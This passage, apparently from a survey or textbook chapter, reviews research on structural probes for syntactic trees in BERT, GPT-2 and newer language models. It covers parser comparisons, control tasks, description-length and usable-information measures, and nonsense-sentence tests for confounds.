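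Researchers still use the structural probe on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 13 probes whose best UUAS ranged from 56 to 67, with distance correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. Accuracy rose to a plateau in the middle layers and then declined, as in the 2019 results. These probes used Universal Dependencies trees for English web text, so their lower scores don't show that newer models encode less syntax. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, accuracy varied widely with the dependency relation and with the number of words between head and dependent.

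### The comparison with a parser

A deeper network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledged. They wanted to test a strict hypothesis about distances, not to build the best parser. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, raised a harder objection by comparing the probe with a parser that was no more complex. Their parser has the same matrix B and the same distance function, and differs only in its loss. For a sentence with true tree t, the loss is

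Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈ₜ d_B(wᵢ, wⱼ) − minₜ′ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈ₜ′ d_B(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The first term is the total predicted length of the true links, and the second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. When the two trees are the same, the loss is zero. Otherwise, training shortens the true links and lengthens the wrong ones. The structural probe has to put "store" four units from "was", but the parser only needs to place linked words close together and unlinked words far apart.

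On multilingual BERT, which Google trained on text in 104 languages, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the parser's distances by counting links in its predicted trees, the two correlations were nearly equal, with the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

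One reviewer objected that the parser's loss requires a tree, so the parser can't show whether the word vectors already encoded trees. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. They saw no reason why a probe should need a different design from a parser, and tentatively recommended UUAS because it is the better-understood score.

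Their result strengthens the case that dependency links are decodable, because it shows that the structural probe underestimates how many links a linear map can recover. The probe's UUAS therefore doesn't measure how much syntax a network contains. The probe's loss is still the more direct test of the original geometric hypothesis, which concerns all pairs of words. That hypothesis could be false even if a parser recovered every link.

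A non-linear version of the probe shows a similar trade-off. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason to assume that BERT encodes trees linearly, and replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This comes from a radial-basis-function kernel, and it adds no learned parameters. UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. The new distance can never exceed 2, however, so it barely distinguishes words that are far apart from words that are farther still. In English the distance correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and this kernel gave the best correlation in only two languages.

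White and colleagues noticed that the kernel resembles BERT's attention, which also uses the exponential of a similarity between transformed vectors. They suggested that BERT may store syntax in a form that its attention can easily use. Their vectors came from the last layer, which doesn't feed into another attention layer, but they argued that successive layers share largely the same space. The other non-linear kernels gave no consistent improvement, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain.

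### The part of the vector that holds the tree

Hewitt and Manning varied k, the number of dimensions after applying B, and found no improvement in UUAS beyond 64 or 128, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. All three models needed about the same number of dimensions. Giving each link its own direction would fit any sentence of up to 65 words exactly in 64 dimensions.

This small subspace could still overlap with the ones that hold other information. An ordinary structural probe can't easily settle this, because separately trained probes use different coordinate systems. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, therefore split B into simpler operations. Any matrix is a product UDVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the space (possibly with a reflection), D stretches or shrinks each axis, and U rotates the result. The final rotation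 doesn't change any distances, so they dropped it. The predicted distance becomes

‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, and each entry of d gives the importance of one axis. Several tasks can share the rotation Vᵀ while each learns its own d, and a researcher can then compare which axes they use.

The new probe was about as accurate as the old one on BERT-large, with a UUAS of 82.5 compared with 82.3. A probe that learned distance and depth together found the correct head for 77.5% of words. Depth was highly concentrated. When a penalty pushed most entries of d towards zero, a single axis gave a correlation of 0.82 with depth, compared with 0.86 for the probe without the penalty.

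Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained the probe to predict distances between words in WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words from general to specific, as in "animal", "dog" and "poodle". At layer 16, the probe used 126 axes for syntactic distance and 131 for WordNet distance, with none in common. Syntactic distance shared 23 axes with distance in the sentence, as expected, since linked words tend to be close together. The separation between syntax and WordNet was weaker in the first layer and almost disappeared in the last. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that other annotations of syntax and word meaning might overlap.

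In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) compared subspaces across languages. They trained structural probes on 11 languages and tested whether a map trained on other languages could recover each language's trees. The table gives average UUAS.

| Training data for the probe | UUAS | Gain over the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 | 22.0 |
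| All 11 languages | 74.1 | 19.2 |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 13.7 |

The baselines were a chain and a version of multilingual BERT with random weights in its attention layers. A probe that had never seen the test language achieved about 70% of the possible gain, so a large part of the tree lies in a subspace that the languages share. But the overlap is far from complete. For Chinese, a probe trained on the other ten languages reached a UUAS of 51.3, only 7 points above the baseline and 15 below a probe trained on Chinese.

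The shared subspace doesn't depend on a single word order, at least for adjectives. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put them before the noun, such as English and German, recovered 86% of French adjective-noun links when the adjective came after the noun and 84% when it came before. But adjectives are often next to their nouns in either order, so closeness may account for some of this success.

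### Relation labels and direction

A perfect distance probe predicts the same tree shape for *The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog*. The depth probe can't distinguish them either, because subject and object are both one link below the verb. A probe needs the labels on the links to tell subject from object.

In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) added a linear classifier to the structural probe. Every word has exactly one incoming relation, so the classifier predicts that relation from the word's own hidden state. The program takes the word with the highest probability of being the root and builds the minimum spanning tree outwards from it, pointing every link away from it. It needs no depth probe.

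Across 13 languages, the probe gave 67% of words the right head and 60% both the right head and the right label. A full parser reached 91% and 88%, but it adjusted 183 million parameters, including those of multilingual BERT itself, while the probe adjusted 127,000. The frozen vectors contain at least as much syntactic information as the probe recovered. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from information the vectors lack and how much from the probe's simplicity.

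Chi and colleagues had already found hints that the direction between two words' vectors indicates the label of their dependency. They subtracted the dependent's vector from the head's in the subspace the distance probe had learned, and plotted the differences. The points formed clusters that largely agreed with the Universal Dependencies labels, although the probe had learned from distances alone.

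Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe to find such directions. Their polar probe uses the length of the difference between two word vectors to predict whether a link exists, and its direction to predict the relation. It adds a second term to the structural probe's loss. For the difference vectors s and s′ of two linked pairs, the new term is

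(cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1[same relation])²

averaged over many such pairs. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the relations match and 0 otherwise. Training therefore aligns all subject links with one another and turns them at right angles to object links. To label a new link, the probe compares it with the average direction for each relation. Whether it points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

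Given one pair of links with the same relation and one pair with different relations, the polar probe gave the matching pair the higher cosine similarity 95% of the time. The structural probe did so 74% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on a network with random weights. The original hidden states reached 80% without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this 80% to words clustering by part of speech. For instance, the difference between a determiner's vector and a noun's tends to point in a similar direction whatever the sentence. This clustering helps distinguish many relations, but not subjects from objects, since both are usually nouns attached to verbs.

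The share of words with the right head and label was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral, each at layer 16. Llama 2 and Mistral are GPT-style models with seven billion parameters, many times more than BERT-large, so greater size didn't make the trees easier to recover. Accuracy peaked at about 128 dimensions. In constructed sentences, the word vectors of a simple clause such as *The book fascinates my teacher* kept nearly the same arrangement when a long relative clause was added to the subject.

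The polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS, although its two goals can't both hold exactly. In *The dog chased the cat*, the two determiner links would point in the same direction. The path from one "the" to the other follows that direction once forwards and once backwards, so those two steps cancel. This leaves a squared distance of 2, when the path's four links require 4. The minimum spanning tree is still correct because linked words are 1 apart and all other pairs are farther apart.

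### How the tree forms across layers

The structural probe gives one UUAS for each layer, which doesn't show whether some parts of the tree become readable in earlier layers than others. *Derivational Probing* (Someya and colleagues, 2025) combined the probe with the expected layer, the measure Tenney, Das and Pavlick used to compare linguistic tasks. At each layer, the researchers trained a structural probe on a learned mixture of that layer and all those below it. They calculated UUAS separately for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, and for the links inside each phrase. In *The film received positive reviews from critics*, the first group includes the link from "received" to "film", and the second includes the link from "reviews" to "positive".

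In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb. Someya and colleagues describe this as building the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth. The data were 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser.

Word distance may account for part of the order in BERT. Links to the main verb usually span more words than links inside a phrase, and Slobodkin and colleagues had shown that the expected layer rises with the length of the span. Comparing links of equal length would separate the two explanations.

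Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with the models' behaviour, using 1,000 agreement pairs such as *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes*. When BERT-base preferred the wrong verb, the links to the main verb tended to become readable in earlier layers than usual. When BERT-large did, they tended to become readable in later layers. They suggest that there is a best range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb. The evidence for this is weak, because BERT-base made only 16 errors and BERT-large 17, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

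## Did the probe find the structure or learn the task?

A structural probe learns its matrix from thousands of sentences paired with their parse trees, so some of the syntax in its predictions could come from the treebank. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt and Manning made their probe linear to keep it from learning to parse.

An extreme case shows why it might be necessary to restrict the probe. Suppose the hidden states preserve every word of a sentence, in order. A probe could then recover the words and run an ordinary parser on them. The parse trees would be excellent, but the network would have contributed only a copy of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019) stated the general problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn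 any task from it.

Hidden states do seem to preserve all the information in the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts give different hidden states. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two texts that shared a hidden state, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the hidden states. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, the theorem covers GPT-style models and holds with probability 1 when the initial weights are random. It applies to the hidden state of the last token, the only one that depends on the whole text.

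### Why "contains information" says too little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this problem into a formal argument. Let S be a sentence, R its hidden states and T a linguistic label, such as a part of speech. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed once R is known. The difference is the mutual information:

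I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The argument has three premises:

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate I(T; R).
2. The network computes R from S alone. By the data processing inequality, a computation can lose information about T but never add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Different sentences have different hidden states, so R determines S. Applying the same inequality in the other direction gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

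BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about a parse as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this without training a probe. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes the conclusion more awkward because it also applies to networks whose weights are still random, so the hidden states of an untrained GPT-style network contain as much information about syntax as those of a trained one.

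Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the correct label surprises it. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, finding the structure and learning the task are the same thing.

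The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise, most obviously the first. Pimentel and colleagues themselves suggested that probing should measure how easily a probe can extract a property, but they left it to others to define "easily".

Their experiments compared deep MLPs trained on multilingual BERT with MLPs trained on fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the label entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fixed vectors left 0.39, so the gain from context was only 0.16 bits. For English dependency labels, the gain was 0.55 of 4.48 bits, or 12%, the largest in any of the languages.

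In theory this gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore contains everything the fixed vector does. But the measured gain for parts of speech was slightly negative in six of the eleven languages. With limited training data, even the best of 50 probes did not extract everything from BERT's vectors, so the measurements already depended on how easily information could be extracted.

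### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang took a more practical approach. They gave the probe a task it could solve only by memorising, and measured how well it did.

A control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word gets the same tag. In *they run* and *a long run*, the real tag of "run" changes from verb to noun, but the control tag might be "adverb" in both. Nothing about English predicts the control tag, so the probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words not in its training data.

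For dependency links, each word was randomly given one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors with one learned matrix. The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

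| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one-layer MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two-layer MLP | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency link, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
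| Dependency link, one-layer MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency link, two-layer MLP | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The linear probe and the one-layer MLP predict parts of speech almost equally accurately, but the MLP is far better at memorising random tags. The MLP's accuracy alone is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, although the linear probe also memorises a good deal.

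Dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes. It made the linear and bilinear probes more selective but barely improved the selectivity of the MLPs. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The one-layer MLP's part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.2, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

The dependency results are harder to interpret. The MLPs found more correct links than the bilinear probe, so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about the tree. The MLPs' selectivity was close to zero, but this doesn't show that they found the links by memorisation. A probe can be good at both tasks for different reasons, because the control rules depend on one word at a time, whereas the head of a real word depends on the sentence.

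Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2) than from the second (96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorised pairs of words and tags. An MLP was about as accurate on an untrained network (97.1) as on ELMo's second layer (97.0), but its selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, against 8.8 on the second layer. For dependency links, the ranking depended on the probe, with the bilinear one slightly more selective on the first layer and the MLP on the second.

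Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. That is a fair point about linguistic competence, but a tag that the probe memorised from the treebank is not evidence about the network. They preferred to alter the hidden states instead of the labels, as when they replaced BERT's vectors with fixed ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are randomised, so the disagreement is mostly about the purpose of probing.

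### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort of reaching it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, which can be small if the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states.

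The receiver doesn't have a trained probe, so its cost has to be part of the message. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes out with no prediction at all. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to compress the next block, retrain on the larger set, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks ending at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

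L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | x from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), for i = 1, …, S − 1

where x stands for the hidden states, y for the labels, and p_θᵢ for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.

Suppose there are 40 words and 16 possible tags, and the blocks end at words 10, 20 and 40. Without prediction, encoding each tag takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The probabilities below are invented and the same for every word in a block to keep the sums simple.

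| Words | Probe trained on | Probability of real tag | Bits | Probability of control tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 1/16 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 1/16 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 11–20 | words 1–10 | 1/4 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 1/16 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 21–40 | words 1–20 | 1/2 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 1/4 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Total | | | 80 | | 120 |

Both probes might be equally accurate after training on all 40 words, but the real tags still have the shorter code because their probe learned to predict them from fewer examples.

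Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's two-layer MLP and control task. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, while the code for the real tags was always shorter. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy also depended on the random seed, whereas their code lengths were clearly different across seeds.

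A second method, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. It led to the same conclusions. The hidden layers of the probes for real tags shrank from 1,000 units to between 33 and 75, and those for control tags to between 137 and 481.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On the edge-probing task for dependency relations, a probe scored 94.0 on ELMo's first layer and 90.3 on a version with random weights above the same word vectors, but the online code was 43% longer for the random version. ELMo's training had therefore made the relations easier to learn, which is better evidence for learned syntax than the accuracy alone. The random version had the longer code in every case except coreference in ELMo's second layer, where its variational code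 was slightly shorter.

Description length doesn't settle every comparison. For parts of speech, it favours ELMo's first layer, while selectivity favours the second. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags, whereas selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the tags than on labels it has to memorise. Belinkov points out that description length still depends on the choice of probe and dataset.

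### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) redefined information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's theory, to use their example, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but the encrypted message is useless to anyone without the key.

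They therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so a neural network can create usable information, just as decryption does. A linear probe might learn little about who chased whom from a sentence's raw words and a lot from BERT's hidden states, even though both contain the same information in Shannon's sense.

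This gives "decodable" a precise meaning, provided the researcher names the family of probes, V. If V is large enough, it is trivially true that BERT's hidden states contain syntax. The claim that a linear probe can predict dependency relations much better from BERT's hidden states than from its word vectors is worth testing because it could be false.

Unlike description length, usable information ignores how many examples it takes to find the best predictor in V. In practice, researchers must estimate it from a sample, and Xu and colleagues proved that the likely error shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the complexity of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare networks, along with a conditional version that measures only what a representation adds to a given baseline.

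### Trees without a trained probe

Another response is to train nothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, recovered trees from BERT by measuring how much each word affects its prediction of every other word. To find the effect of "chef" on "was" in the chef sentence, the method takes three steps:

1. It hides "was" behind BERT's mask token and records the hidden state at that position.
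2. It hides "chef" as well and records the hidden state at the position of "was" again.
3. It takes the distance between the two hidden states as the impact of "chef" on "was".

Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of impacts. A standard parsing algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total impact among those whose links don't cross. BERT's weights stay fixed, and no part of the procedure learns from a treebank.

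The table below shows the percentage of words that received the correct head. The first column covers Wall Street Journal sentences of at most ten words, and the second covers 1,000 sentences from a Universal Dependencies treebank.

| Method | Short news sentences | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Chain making each word's head the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
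| BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 |

BERT scored far above its untrained version, and a probe could not have caused the difference. But BERT's lead over the chain is modest, and Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the recovered dependencies were simple and local. All the methods also received the correct root of each sentence, which may have raised their scores slightly.

Ignoring the direction of links widened BERT's lead on the second treebank, to a UUAS of 52.1 against 39.9 for the chain. Some apparent errors were differences in convention, such as making "on" the head of "on Sunday" when the head in the treebank is "Sunday".

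These scores are well below those of trained structural probes, although the test sentences differ. The impact of one word on another also reflects meaning and common phrases, and the method is not trained, so it cannot learn to ignore them. The scores are therefore a low but fairly secure minimum for how much of the tree BERT's hidden states reflect.

### When two controls disagree

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where a control task and an untrained network led to opposite conclusions about the same probe. Their method uses GPT-2 itself to do the labelling. GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the word or phrase to label, and has to produce a token that stands for the label. Its weights stay frozen, but training adjusts a prefix, a series of vectors that steer the model towards the task.

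One study compared prompting with an MLP probe and a linear probe on part-of-speech tagging, using both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6.

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, control tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
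| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the least selective method on the control task, but the random-network test suggests it is the most trustworthy, because it learned almost nothing from a network with no linguistic structure to find.

Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. All three methods did much worse on the control task with the random network than with trained GPT-2, and prompting fell from 74.5 to 7.7. If the assumption were right, each method's scores would have been about the same on both networks. Memorising a word's tag requires identifying the word, and GPT-2's training evidently makes that easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states.

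The random-network test has a weakness too. A prefix works through the network's own layers, so it may fail on a random network because those layers can't make use of it. A prefix could still learn part of the task on a trained network, a risk Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison of the other two methods is also confounded, because the linear probe used only the last layer while the MLP used a mixture of layers.

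### Simple or complex probes

By 2026 the usual advice was to start with a simple probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends the least expressive probe that works, with control tasks as a baseline, and suggests caution when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails. It also warns of a similar problem with interventions, where a complex enough map can make even a random network appear to carry out a chosen procedure.

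The choice between linear and non-linear probes often makes little difference to comparisons. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes on principle, after preliminary tests in which non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can still reverse a comparison, as it did for ELMo's layers.

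A firm rule against complex probes would miss real structure, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several properties that networks encode non-linearly, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on six models to predict the answers to twelve tasks. In one case, the MLP placed the correct answer among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 8% for two linear methods and 35% for the MLP on a control task. But on a task about the colours of objects, the MLP scored between 82% and 88% on every model and did at least as well on the control, so without the control it would have produced six false positives.

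Sometimes the problem is the labels rather than the probe. The same survey describes a small GPT model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes identified the pieces on the board as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A more complex probe could have used whose turn it was to recover the colours, and a researcher might then have concluded that the model encoded colour in a complicated way. A treebank's labels could mislead a researcher in the same way.

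The other remedies remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description length, and researchers have adapted control tasks to new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether they would help the model solve a problem. The likely shortcut was a state's position in the reasoning, so one control gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control. Such a control rules out only the shortcut it imitates. Hewitt and Liang's version tests for memorised words, so a probe that identified subjects by their place before the verb could easily pass it.

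## Does the probe read syntax or something that goes with it?

A probe that identified subjects by their place before the verb would be relying on a confound, a property that usually accompanies the label but doesn't define it. Syntactic links have several such confounds. Linked words tend to be close together in the sentence. They also tend to make sense together, so a reader given "chef", "soup" and "ate" in any order can guess which word is the subject and which is the object. And many words nearly always play the same grammatical role.

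Parts of speech are the simplest case. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that predicts each word's part of speech with 85% accuracy. Most words occur almost exclusively with one tag, so the probe may be identifying the word and predicting its usual tag. If so, its accuracy shows that the hidden states encode the word's identity, but gives little evidence about whether they encode how the sentence uses the word.

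A highly selective probe may still be reading something that goes with syntax rather than syntax itself. Nouns tend to have similar vectors even without context, so a linear probe can learn roughly where the nouns are and classify nouns it has never seen. The same probe would do badly on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which follow no such pattern, so it would be highly selective without using any information about the sentence.

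### Nonsense sentences

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky offered *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* as a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on the same principle and named it after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They made the sentences in three steps:

1. They took one-syllable pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, from a list that another researcher had checked for plausibility.
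2. They added regular English endings by rule, which gave 1,361 different words.
3. In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords of the same detailed part of speech, wherever they had one.

Replacing the content words in *The dogs chase the cats* with nonsense words might give *The blorks frimp the snoves*. The function words, endings, word order and syntax tree stay the same. A probe that reads only syntax should do equally well on both sentences.

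Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences: the structural probe and the equally simple parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with it. They used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still scored above the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fixed word vectors combined with position information.

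The structural probe kept less of its advantage. Its baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, returns a tree built from the links most common at that length in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a chain linking each word to the next.

Both probes had therefore been using meaning to find links. Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because a probe that learns from ordinary sentences can be expected to pick up cues from meaning. Training the probes on nonsense too would have tested the models more fairly, but it required more pseudowords than they had. They also warned that even a high score on nonsense would not be enough evidence of syntax, because unlabelled trees are easy to predict. Five words can form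 only 125 undirected, unlabelled trees, and some of these are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 relation labels they counted, there are 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possibilities, or just over a billion.

Pseudowords also create a new problem, since the models have never seen them and may represent them poorly. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided this by building nonsense sentences from real words in five languages. They replaced each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, relation to its head and kinds of dependents. They then used language-specific rules to fix details such as "a" before a vowel. Annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical.

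Arps and colleagues used the labelled probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. On multilingual BERT, the share of English words assigned the right head fell only from 74.2% to 70.4%. Across the five languages, the fall ranged from 3.2 points in Russian to 7.3 in Arabic. For mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model, the fall was larger, at 5.4 to 12.6 points. The probe also lost more accuracy in finding heads than in naming relations, which depend more on the words themselves.

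The probes and models differ from those in the Jabberwocky test, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the smaller losses suggest that the 15-point fall came partly from unfamiliar words, not just missing meaning. The real-word test has one remaining confound. A subject is replaced by a word that has been a subject elsewhere, so a probe can still use information about the word's usual role. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements by part of speech alone, the probe did worse, although those sentences may also have been less grammatical.

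### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

Nonsense words don't change how far apart linked words are. To study this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral and scored individual links instead of whole sentences.

On ordinary text, the probes missed more links when more words separated the head from its dependent and when the head was deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, they did about as well as plain distances between the hidden states, which need no training. The surprisal of the two words (how unexpected they were to the model) made almost no difference. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky result, because an unexpected real word still has its usual meaning and grammatical behavior.

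Distance and depth often increase together in ordinary text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 simple sentences to vary the two more independently.

| Construction | Example | What the construction varies |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance from subject to verb |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance, and the number of interfering nouns |
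| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth and distance, in opposite directions |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, at a constant distance |

When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's. In right-branching sentences, accuracy fell with depth but recovered in the last clause. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost clause is the deepest, but its subject and verb are next to each other ("fox protects"), and the probes found that link more often than those in the outer clauses. Distance therefore mattered more than depth. Finding the innermost link is weak evidence that the probes read syntax, since untrained distances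 found it just as well.

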